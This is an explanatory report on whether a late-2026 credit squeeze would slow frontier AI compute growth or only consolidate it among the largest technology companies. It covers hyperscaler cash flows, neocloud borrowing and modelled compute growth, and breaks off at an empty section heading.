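# Would a financial shock slow frontier AI progress or only consolidate it?

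## What would a financial shock to AI be, and what are the two views?

Frontier AI means models at or near the highest current capability, which only a few organisations develop. Developing them takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), supplied by data centers full of specialised chips. Developers use it to train new models, run finished ones for customers and test research ideas. Someone has to pay for the buildings, chips and electricity well before the models earn enough to cover them. A financial shock is a sudden fall in the money available for this from lenders, the stock market or private investors.

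By late 2026, a financial shock to AI was no longer hypothetical. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. People disagree about what a deeper and longer shortage would do. Some expect it to slow AI progress, which has depended on ever more compute. Others expect rich companies to take over weaker ones and keep building, leaving fewer developers but the same pace of progress.

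### Who pays for the compute

The largest payers are the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the biggest scale. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Meta, and Oracle is often counted among them. Profits from their older businesses, such as advertising, shopping and office software, cover much of the cost. The financial journalist 董 reported in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, will come to roughly $700 billion in 2026.

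Even the hyperscalers' profits no longer cover their spending. The usual measure is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. A company that brings in $100 billion and spends $130 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of minus $30 billion, and has to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to close the gap. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out near minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages corporate bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt, so he is well informed but may also have a stake in how they perform. By his count, Amazon had issued about $99 billion of bonds in 2026 by late November, Alphabet about $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. Morningstar's *BOE Warns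 Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers' AI-related bonds will pass $305 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 figure.

Besides issuing bonds, a hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow the money and build a data center, then sign a long lease on it. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. They work much like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. If the separate company cannot renew its loans, or if its lenders call on a guarantee, the trouble can spread to the hyperscaler.

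Neoclouds are newer firms that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. They have no advertising or shopping business to fall back on. CoreWeave, one of the best known, owes about $50 billion and loses money (Preda, *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*, 2026). Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi as a bridge until it could borrow for longer, and Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes such short loans, and loans secured on hardware, as the way neoclouds now fund themselves. A firm with a loan this short has to find new lenders within a year even if it buys no more chips.

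Independent labs are AI developers that have no parent company with other profits to fund them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main examples. Google DeepMind is not independent, because Alphabet can fund it from search advertising. Independent labs rely on money from customers and investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The labs rent most of their compute under multiyear contracts, and Anthropic's draft listing documents put its commitments above $500 billion, according to 董. Cloud companies count these contracts as future revenue and borrow against it.

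Finally, chip makers invest in their own customers. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has bought shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips. Hyperscalers do something similar when they invest in a lab that then rents their data centers. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026), Vamvakidis and Wu of the International Monetary Fund examined 14 of these circular deals made since 2023 and counted about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, given in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a lab that receives such funding gets into trouble, its suppliers have to lower their revenue forecasts, its investors have to mark down their stakes, and the debt that depended on both becomes riskier.

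So the list of payers looks more diverse than it is. Only the hyperscalers' existing profits and AI customers' payments come from completed sales. Nearly all the other money is an advance on expected future sales.

### Three kinds of shock

In a credit crunch, lenders cut their lending or charge far more for it. Neoclouds and small data-center developers are affected first. *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (金融界, 2026) reports that in October 2026, when some AI bonds and loans were already yielding more than 10%, Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail without new funding. It also reports that the largest technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in a single week that month. The consolidation view depends on this gap between strong and weak borrowers. The gap may not last, because the largest companies back many of the weaker projects with their own balance sheets, as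 analysts at the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out in the same article.

A fall in share prices works differently. It takes no cash out of a company that pays for data centers from profits, though it may make shareholders less patient with the spending. It first hurts firms that must sell shares to cover their losses, such as startups and independent labs. Large falls are fairly common. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calculated from option prices in 2024 that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year (Todd (2024), *AI stocks could crash*). In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia lost 46% in seven weeks, according to 虎嗅网, and Anthropic completed its very large listing that same season. A fall in an AI company's share price is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that labs have run out of money.

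The third possibility is that customers buy less AI than the builders planned for. Independent labs lose income first, then the cloud companies that rent compute to them, then the chip makers. This could happen even if sales don't shrink. Todd thought that a single year in which AI revenue failed to double might be enough to set off a sell-off, and BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) likewise said the boom's survival depended on firms meeting high earnings expectations. Weak demand is the hardest case for anyone who expects the hyperscalers' wealth to keep construction going, because it removes the reason to build as well as the means. Brill regards construction running ahead of demand as the central credit risk, whether or not the hyperscalers can repay their debts. The effect on AI progress is partly offset because the owners of chips that customers stop renting can use them for their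 own research.

One shock tends to set off another. *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, summarises an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the investor Ruchir Sharma. He expects rising long-term interest rates to tighten credit, tighter credit to halt the expansion of AI firms, and share prices then to collapse.

The cause of a shock matters when interpreting its effects. Disappointing new models would be evidence about the technology, whereas higher interest rates would not. Todd notes that a stall in capabilities would probably cause a crash too. Anyone who blamed slow progress after such a crash on a shortage of money would be reversing cause and effect.

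### The slowdown view

A reader who commented on Todd's post stated this view most clearly. The reader argued that when lenders and investors provide less money, firms install less new compute. Labs then have less compute than they planned on, so they train smaller models and run fewer experiments, and capabilities improve more slowly. The reader added that a boom draws researchers into the field and that a bust would probably stop that growth too. The reader also suggested that slower progress could put off investors, which would slow progress further.

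The reader compared AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, which suggests that somewhat more or less money would hardly have changed the phones. AI developers, by contrast, have so far found a use for all the compute they could buy. By this reasoning, an AI bust would harm AI more than the dot-com crash of 2000 harmed the internet.

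Todd agreed that if investment in compute "declines significantly and stays down", AI progress would slow a lot for as long as the decline lasted. But he doubted that a crash in share prices would necessarily cut investment, since hyperscalers' revenues do not swing much with the economy. He added that compute arrives long after the decision to pay for it, so a cut made today might not slow progress for a couple of years, and by then new advances could have brought investors back. The reader found the point about delay persuasive and dropped most of the feedback loop argument.

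In the same reply, however, Todd said his first objection had seemed stronger to him when he wrote the post. Since then, debt had come to fund much more of the investment, and hyperscalers' capital expenditure had grown relative to their revenue. The post itself is milder than the comments beneath it. In the post, he expected a crash to bring a "modest lengthening" of the time until very advanced AI, and guessed that a halving of AI share prices might move his own estimate by a couple of years.

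Others offer less argument for the view and are more hopeful that it is true. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay by opponents of the labs, predicts that a crash would leave the labs short of funds and their executives distracted, and treats this as an opening to restrain them. This is a claim about the labs' political strength, and it could be true even if they kept training larger models throughout the crash.

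### The consolidation view

In the consolidation view, firms with heavy debts or no profits run out of money. Stronger companies buy them, buy their chips and data centers, or hire their staff. The stronger companies then keep adding compute at the old rate, so capability grows as it would have without the shock, but under fewer owners.

The people who make the first half of this argument mostly worry about power. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroad age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The economics writer Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, agrees that the big technology companies are organised well enough to gain from the aftermath.

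*Bubble Politics*, which the AI policy writer Leicht wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, makes the fullest case for the second half of the consolidation view, that scaling goes on regardless. Leicht thinks a speculative bubble can form around a real technology. He argues that investors have bet on futures that can't all happen, such as one in which a few countries run AI for everyone and one in which every country needs its own data centers. Some of those bets must fail, and nervous investors may then sell the rest. But he thinks the big developers depend less on any one of these futures, and he believed that investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. He grants that a bust would lower the developers' valuations, reduce their access to compute and cause them to lose some talent. He does not predict takeovers, so the full consolidation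 view requires combining his argument with Wheeler's.

His point about committed money has held up less well than the rest. A commitment is only as reliable as the finances of whoever made it, and in 2026 many of those who had made commitments were borrowing to meet them.

There is some historical evidence for the takeover half of the argument. A study of 914 AI companies published by 虎嗅网 found that, over forty years, other firms absorbed between 60% and 80% of those that failed. Funding for particular kinds of AI collapsed, with office-automation software losing 86% in two years, but total private investment in AI never halved for long because investors moved on to the next kind. However, most of the failed companies were much smaller than their buyers, and none had made $500 billion in financial commitments. The number of companies absorbed also doesn't show whether their research continued.

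### Both views can be true

A takeover changes who owns existing chips but doesn't add any. If a hyperscaler spends $50 billion on a bankrupt neocloud, it gets data centers that were already running and has $50 billion less for new ones. Consolidation and a slowdown in building can therefore happen together, and several observers expect roughly that. According to a summary by 虎嗅网, Sharma expects a mass clear-out among some 70,000 AI startups, after which a few survivors carry the technology forward. Parekh thinks the data centers will get built, "just slower". The slowdown and consolidation views differ only on whether the survivors would keep adding compute and improving their models as fast as the whole field did before.

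Even there, much depends on what "slow" means. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and had planned to add another 100 in the coming year. If a shock halves the additions, the world still ends the year with 150 units, 50% more than it started with. Building has slowed sharply, but every surviving lab may have more compute than ever. Capabilities also depend on better methods, and a lab that is short of money can run fewer products to protect its research. But researchers test new methods on the same chips, so a shortage could hold back methods too. Slower compute growth might therefore affect capabilities late, weakly or with full force, and a fall in chip orders is not enough to tell which.

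## How does tighter credit slow the growth of AI compute?

Credit affects AI compute mainly through construction. A developer borrows to build a data center, rents it to a tenant such as Meta or Anthropic, and repays the lenders from the rent. When lenders charge more, some projects become unprofitable, and the computing power they would have supplied is delayed or never built. The autumn of 2026 is a useful test because, within a few weeks, borrowing became much harder for AI firms and then partly eased.

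### From a higher interest rate to a missing data center

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price they pay. At the start of 2026 the safest data-center bonds yielded less than 5%. By October similar bonds yielded nearly 7%. A Morgan Stanley strategist quoted by 金融界 thought such bonds would be much harder to issue once borrowing costs came close to 8%. Developers often can't raise rents to match because they have already signed long leases.

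Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, all of it borrowed, and brings in $80 million a year after running costs. At 5% interest, the developer pays lenders $50 million a year and keeps $30 million. At 7% it keeps $10 million, and at 8% it keeps nothing and has no reason to build. Riskier projects have higher expected returns but also higher borrowing rates. 董 reported that financing costs had brought some projects close to break-even, and gave the example of a project that must return 12% and has to borrow at nearly that rate.

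Banks can also reach their lending limits. A bank that finances a data center usually plans to sell much of the loan, or pass on its risk, and then lend again. If buyers offer only 90 cents on the dollar, the bank must take a loss or keep the loan. A lending executive at a large European bank told reporters that selling such debt or shifting the risk could take five months, and that the bank was near its limit for the sector, according to 金融界. Some of the insurers that usually take on part of the risk were near their limits too. A bank in this position may stop making AI loans even if it expects every existing one to be repaid.

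Delay makes the problem worse, because some tenants can leave if a building is late. One hedge fund turned down a deal after finding a clause that let the tenant leave if the project ran three months late. Parekh noted that Anthropic can exit a $45 billion contract with the neocloud Nscale if a large site in West Virginia is delayed. So a developer that waits too long for a loan may lose the tenant whose rent was supposed to repay it.

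Tighter credit affects compute after the delay that Todd described. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, was preparing a bond sale of about $5 billion in early December 2026, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026). The bonds would fund a campus in Kentucky that Anthropic will rent. Construction should finish by 2028, according to Ad Valorem's *The AI Debt Squeeze* (2026), an AI-generated market note that summarises company announcements and Bloomberg reports. If investors had refused to buy those bonds, the world would have had just as much compute in 2026 and probably through most of 2027.

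### The squeeze of autumn 2026

The most quoted sign of trouble was the fall in AI-related borrowing between June and September. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, Axios, 16 October 2026) took it as evidence that investors were losing interest in AI. But comparing those two months exaggerates the fall. June was the busiest month of the year, and another month was quieter than September, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. AI firms borrowed $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. September's $23 billion was a little under half the monthly average of about $52 billion.

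Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described a market on 22 September in which buyers competed for the bonds of banks and industrial firms but were cautious about AI bonds. Prices for AI debt also fell, which is harder to explain by timing than a quiet month is.

The largest case involved a campus in New Mexico that Oracle had agreed to rent. Banks had lent about $18 billion for it and were trying to sell the loan. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, and lists construction delays, Oracle's growing debts and doubts about the power supply as reasons. Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse it from a contract, and tried to postpone its payments. According to 董, people familiar with the loan told reporters that Oracle would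 owe rent even if the power never came. Even so, one banker expected some lenders to ask for stricter terms on other projects.

In mid-October, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%, and its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. The shares rebounded after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke up for the company. The higher bond yield shows roughly what interest a new lender would demand, though it does not raise the interest CoreWeave pays on its existing bonds. Parekh, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations. The company signs leases of 15 years or more on its buildings but rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it has to keep finding customers.

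Weaker firms could not easily raise money by selling shares instead. Mills reported that Firmus, an AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, also put its listing on hold. It had not finished any data centers and needed $174 billion to fulfill its contracts.

Nebius could still borrow, but for a much shorter time. In July it took out a $775 million loan that runs until 2030, at 2.50 percentage points above a benchmark US interest rate (Stanciuc, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, 2026). In October it took out a 364-day loan of $3.5 billion from Citi, with a margin that starts at 2.75 points and rises to as much as 3.50 (Morningstar, *Nebius Shares Down on $3.5 Billion Loan for Data Centers, GPUs*, 2026). The loans are not quite comparable, because chips already in service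 backed the July loan and the October loan is partly for new building. Still, the starting margin rose by only 0.25 points while the term fell from about four years to one.

Nebius has to repay the Citi loan by 16 October 2027, and the interest margin rises every 90 days until then (Sean, 2026, *Bridge Facility, Explained*). A data center that takes two years to build will still be earning nothing when a one-year loan falls due.

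There is much less evidence that the squeeze stopped construction. Early on, 董 reported that no large deal had collapsed because of weak pricing. A bond investor told reporters that many developers cared more about finishing quickly than about the cost of borrowing. By late October, some lenders were refusing deals outright. 金融界 reported that the investment firm KKR was avoiding remote data centers that would be hard to reuse when their leases ended, and that Carlyle had passed on several deals. Lenders had become more selective and made AI construction more expensive, but few known cancellations resulted from tighter credit alone.

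### What reopened, and whether the midterms caused the pause

The largest borrowers were the first to return to the market. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that by 2 November SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt financing and Oracle was planning to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds. Analysts at Bank of America said capital was still ample for firms with strong credit ratings and for projects that suppliers guaranteed.

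Developers with weak credit ratings had to wait until 7 December, when two of them ended a gap of about two months in sales of junk bonds, the bonds of riskier borrowers (Newspim's *AI 데이터센터 업체들 하이일드 본드 시장 복귀* (2026)). One of them, Applied Digital, priced $1.49 billion of five-year bonds for a Louisiana building that a Meta subsidiary will rent. The bonds pay 8.5% a year and investors bought them at 95.6 cents on the dollar, according to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital prices $1.49B 8.500% secured notes* (2026). The yield is therefore about 9.6%.

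Early in the squeeze, CleanSpark, another developer building for Meta, sold bonds paying 7.875% at 98.5 cents on the dollar, one of the steepest discounts in a year at the time. Comparing two different developers gives only a rough guide, but credit seems to have returned at a higher price than the one that first worried people. A CoreWeave executive had told The Information that "Capital markets will always have money" to build for customers with strong credit ratings. Applied Digital's sale fits that claim, though the money may cost nearly 10%.

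TeraWulf needed a guarantor as well as a well-known tenant, Anthropic. According to Ad Valorem, Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent until Anthropic has held a strong credit rating for three months, which TeraWulf expects around 2028. The lenders are relying on Google's finances at least as much as on Anthropic's.

The US midterm elections of 3 November could explain the pause. Data centers had become a campaign issue, and lenders might reasonably have waited to see who would write the rules. Parekh cited a poll in which more than 60% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, and more than 1,000 communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year.

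Morgan Stanley gave three other reasons for the drop in borrowing in September, 高 reported. Companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, projects were running into trouble over permits, power and local politics, and a jump in interest rates had forced some borrowers to reopen negotiations. The bank did not name the election as a cause. It called the drop a pause and expected borrowing to pick up by the end of the year, though it earns fees from selling bonds and so had some reason to be optimistic.

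The election seems to have played a small part, since large companies were already borrowing tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October, before the vote, and the junk-bond market stayed closed for almost five weeks after it. Local opposition matters more than the election date because it can delay a permit or a grid connection at any time of year, and lenders charge for that risk.

Even on the day the junk-bond market reopened, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neocloud capital expenditure for 2027 to 2030 by 40%, from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion, according to Ad Valorem. Bloomberg Intelligence blamed both expensive credit and delays in getting power and permits.

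### Do firms build less when they cannot borrow?

It is hard to prove that a shortage of credit reduces investment, because lenders often cut lending just when customers cut spending. A firm that stops building in a recession may have lost its loan, its orders or both. *Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis* (Almeida, Campello, Laranjeira and Weisbenner, 2012) separates the effect of lost credit from that of lost orders.

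The economists looked at US companies with long-term debt when credit markets seized up in August 2007. Some had more than a fifth of that debt falling due within the next year, when it was hardest to replace. Others had little due until well after the crisis. The firms had mostly taken on this debt years earlier, so whether it fell due during the crisis was largely a matter of luck. They matched each exposed firm with others of similar size, industry, profitability and credit rating, and compared how much each group changed its investment.

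The exposed firms cut their quarterly investment, measured as a share of capital, by 2.5 percentage points more than the matched firms did. This extra cut equaled about a third of their pre-crisis investment. Both groups faced the same weak economy, so the difference probably came from the debt.

Nebius is in a similar position because it has a loan due in October 2027. If credit is tight that month, it may have to use cash meant for chips to repay Citi. But the study compares firms with one another, so it can't show how much total investment fell. Part of the gap could come from matched firms expanding as they took business from exposed ones, in which case total investment fell by less than the gap suggests. Those who argue that a shock would only consolidate AI expect this kind of shift, with rich companies building what weaker ones cannot. The study therefore supports the claim that a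 credit crunch makes affected firms build less, but it doesn't show whether other firms make up the loss.

### How much less compute would there be?

The total stock of installed compute can keep growing even when the yearly flow of new chips slows sharply, as the earlier example showed. A more realistic estimate has to include the earlier growth in that flow. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

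Suppose the world added 100 units of compute last year, and additions have always grown 2.5-fold a year. Then it added 40 units the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total stock of about 167 units, ignoring retired chips. If this growth continues, the world adds 250 units next year and ends it with 417, which is 2.5 times the starting stock. The table compares this planned path with three worse years. The last column shows how much earlier the planned path would have reached the same stock.

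| What happens next year | Units added | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions grow 2.5-fold, as planned | 250 | 417 | 2.5-fold | none |
| A third of spending is borrowed, and half of that disappears | 208 | 375 | 2.25-fold | about 6 weeks |
| Additions stay flat | 100 | 267 | 1.6-fold | about 6 months |
| Additions halve | 50 | 217 | 1.3-fold | almost 9 months |

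In the second row, firms lose half of the money they borrow, which is a sixth of their budget, and compute additions still grow about 2.1-fold. Mills put the borrowed share of AI capital expenditure at a third, but the Goldman Sachs figure behind that estimate is a forecast for big technology companies in 2027. The calculation also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money and that spending a sixth less means adding a sixth less compute.

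The Bloomberg Intelligence cut would slow growth even less. It removes about $515 billion over four years, or $129 billion a year. *AI争夺资本！* (董, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's researchers in October had expected the large cloud companies and neoclouds together to spend nearly $4.5 trillion over three years. That is about $1.5 trillion a year, so the cut is less than a tenth of the total. If the other companies spent as planned, the stock of compute would still grow about 2.4-fold in the first year. Total spending depends more on whether the richest companies can keep spending than on what happens to the neoclouds.

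Epoch AI's estimates of the actual stock are close to this simple model. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The average since 2022 is higher, about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), because that period includes the 2023 surge in chip sales.

Keeping additions of compute flat would also take a bigger financial shock than it might seem, because newer chips do more work and a company can add more compute while buying the same number. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power (You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). The gain is even larger for running AI agents. Li found that capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in the year when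 raw compute grew 2.6-fold, largely because of newer chips. A firm that stops buying chips loses this improvement as well as the additional chips.

The length of the shock matters at least as much as its depth. If additions stayed at 100 for two years, the stock would reach 367 units instead of the planned 1,042, putting it more than a year behind plan. In a report that Fortune (2026) quoted, the Bank for International Settlements warned that disappointing returns could turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust". If developers merely sell the same bonds two months late, their buildings may be about two months late, provided their tenants wait.

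A world total also doesn't show which labs lose compute. A lab that rents from a financially strong cloud company might notice no change, while a lab waiting for one large neocloud campus could lose most of the compute it had planned to use for a new model.

### Why the loss could be smaller

The chips in a data center remain usable after its owner fails. Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree warned in late 2025 that overbuilding could bankrupt some owners (Fortune, 2025). Their lenders would then want someone to run the servers and collect rent. Old chips may be worth running for a long time. A CoreWeave executive told The Information that chips several generations old were still earning strong returns, though CoreWeave's own finances depend on that being true.

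If a data center company fails, its unfinished sites still need funding. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August 2026 and plans for nearly 500,000, according to Parekh. If Nscale failed, a buyer could keep the 25,000 chips running, but someone would still have to pay for the rest. KKR's worry about reusing remote sites suggests that nobody would buy some of the half-built ones.

Whether chip rental prices fall in a bust depends on what caused it. They fall if customers want less AI, because owners with spare chips must cut their prices, and this helps any lab that still has money. But if lenders pull back while demand holds steady, fewer new chips come into service, and rents should hold up or rise. A fire sale of existing chips wouldn't change this, because it doesn't add to the supply.

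Late 2026 looked more like a shortage than a glut. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) wrote that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated on 18 November, also described demand for AI chips as outrunning supply. In a shortage, higher rents can make some new projects profitable despite higher interest rates. If the $1 billion data center described earlier earned $100 million a year from a new tenant instead of $80 million, its developer could pay 8% interest and still keep $20 million.

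Customers can also fund capital spending by paying in advance. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter of 2026 included advance payments, which covered 50% to 60% of the related capital spending, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Secures Access to $3.5 Billion Citi Financing Facility* (2026). This works only if the customer has cash or can borrow more cheaply than Nebius, and it shifts some of neoclouds' dependence from banks to their largest customers.

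Tighter credit also slows compute growth less where something else was already holding up construction. In August 2026 The Next Web's *AI's power crunch is sending data-centre builders to the banks* called electricity the main limit on AI. At least 47 large US data-center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked during the year, and Bernstein analysts considered only about 35% of the planned US pipeline credible, as Parekh reported. One of Nscale's British sites may not get grid power until the 2030s. If a bank refuses to lend for such a site, almost no compute is lost over the next few years.

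By October some chip sellers thought money was becoming the tighter limit. The head of Broadcom warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and Huang said that neoclouds had enormous demand but little capital, according to Ma. Both men sell chips to borrowers, so they gain when lenders are generous, but they also see orders early. Broadcom's shipments doubled in the third quarter, but customers probably arranged the money for those chips before the squeeze.

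Power and credit are also hard to separate. Lenders want proof that a data center will have electricity before they commit billions of dollars, but a developer may need billions of dollars to secure that electricity. Oracle's campus in New Mexico ran into both problems, and banks could not sell the project's loan at full price, partly because of doubts about its power supply.

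## Could the largest technology companies keep spending?

The consolidation view depends on Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta having money to spare in a credit crunch. The money they had left after capital expenditure fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blogger's tally of their spending. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four spent more cash than their businesses brought in.

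### Cash in and cash out

The table covers July to September 2026, except for the last column, which gives each company's plan for the whole year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Spending cut needed to break even | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | – | 45.2 | +18.6 | none | 170 |
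| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | -9.1 | 18% | 195–205 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | -2.1 | 6% | 135–145 |
| Amazon | about 42 | 75.9 | -33.5 | 44% | 220 |

The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. 王 warns that the companies don't all define the terms the same way. Microsoft's capital expenditure includes leased equipment that it pays for over several years, so adding that total to free cash flow would overstate its cash from operations. Amazon's cash from operations is the sum of its free cash flow and the capital expenditure reported by 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

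Search advertising no longer covers Google's spending on AI. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $12.2 billion more than the entire operating income of Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube.

### Why these companies are not insolvent

A company is insolvent when it can't pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Alphabet is far from meeting either condition. It made a profit of $26.2 billion in the same quarter that its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion.

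Both figures are correct because profit and cash flow treat a new data center differently. When Alphabet buys a server, it subtracts the full price from free cash flow immediately. It subtracts the price from profit gradually over the server's expected six-year life, as a cost called depreciation. Servers and network equipment made up about 65% of its recent infrastructure spending, or roughly $33 billion in the quarter. Those purchases will reduce its profit by about $1.4 billion in each of the next 24 quarters.

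Alphabet has yet to deduct most of the cost of the boom from its profits. Depreciation was only $8.4 billion in the third quarter, though it had risen 49% in a year. An AI practitioner who spoke to 王 thought several quarters of negative free cash flow could simply reflect the investment cycle. The test is whether later revenue covers depreciation, running costs, interest and the next generation of hardware. The cloud businesses are doing well by that standard so far. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, earned $17.8 billion.

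### Spending without borrowing

In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Without new money from lenders or investors, it would have had to cut that spending by $9.1 billion, or 18%, to break even. Meta would have had to cut about 6%, because its operations brought in $32.8 billion that quarter and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion (杨 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*).

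These percentages depend heavily on the period. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine during the quarter, and without it the necessary cut would have been about 8%. Over the first nine months of 2026, the cut would have been less than 4%. But Alphabet's plan for the year implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations brought in no more cash than in the third quarter, it would have to cut that spending by 33% to 42%.

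A full year is a better guide to Amazon's finances than one quarter because so much of its retail business depends on the holidays. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of cash from operations over the year to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. To bring free cash flow to zero, it would have needed to cut capital spending by about 20%. Some of that cut could have come from outside AI, since Amazon's capital budget also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In the third quarter, however, even eliminating all capital spending outside AWS would not quite have brought free cash flow to zero.

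Together, the three companies' shortfalls came to about $45 billion, or 21% of the $210 billion that all four spent. If each had spent no more than its own cash flow, the four would have spent about $166 billion. That would have been some 45% more than in the same quarter of 2025, compared with the actual increase of 84%. A complete loss of outside funding would therefore have slowed their building a great deal, but it would still have grown.

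Savings would delay a cut in spending. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, $32 billion more than it needed to cover its shortfall. If it had kept the extra money, it could have covered a shortfall of the same size for another 3.5 quarters. The money would last 1 to 1.5 quarters at the spending pace planned for the end of the year.

Microsoft could also free up cash for chips by suspending payments to shareholders. Its *FY27 Q1* results include $10.2 billion of dividends and share buybacks (purchases of its own shares), more than half of its free cash flow. Alphabet made no buybacks that quarter, so it can't save anything by stopping them, and the 18% cut would have left it with nothing for dividends.

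Takeovers would draw on the same money. After paying its shareholders, Microsoft had about $8.4 billion left for the quarter. At that rate, it would need a year and a half to save $50 billion, the price of the hypothetical bankrupt neocloud described earlier. Microsoft could instead borrow or pay in its own shares, and the other three companies would have to do one or the other.

### What the companies plan to do

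None of the four companies announced a pullback in response to the autumn's credit squeeze. Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July, and stood at $720 billion to $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

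The largest technology companies expect to spend more in 2027. Alphabet said its capital expenditure would "increase significantly", and Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, and 王 mentions an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion.

At that level of spending, the companies' cash flow will take years to recover. The rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) expects the combined free cash flow of six companies to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, 王 reported. The six are the four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX, which are also building heavily. Brill expects similar timing.

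If the four planned to spend $1 trillion in 2027 and a funding freeze left them short by the $200 billion that Brill forecasts, they would have to cut spending by a fifth, to $800 billion. That is only about a tenth more than in 2026. This rough estimate combines forecasts that may cover slightly different companies, and it ignores savings. Still, it suggests that the hyperscalers' own cash could roughly sustain the 2026 level of building, while most of the growth planned for 2027 needs outside money. Better chips would let them add somewhat more compute for the same price.

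### Obligations outside the balance sheet

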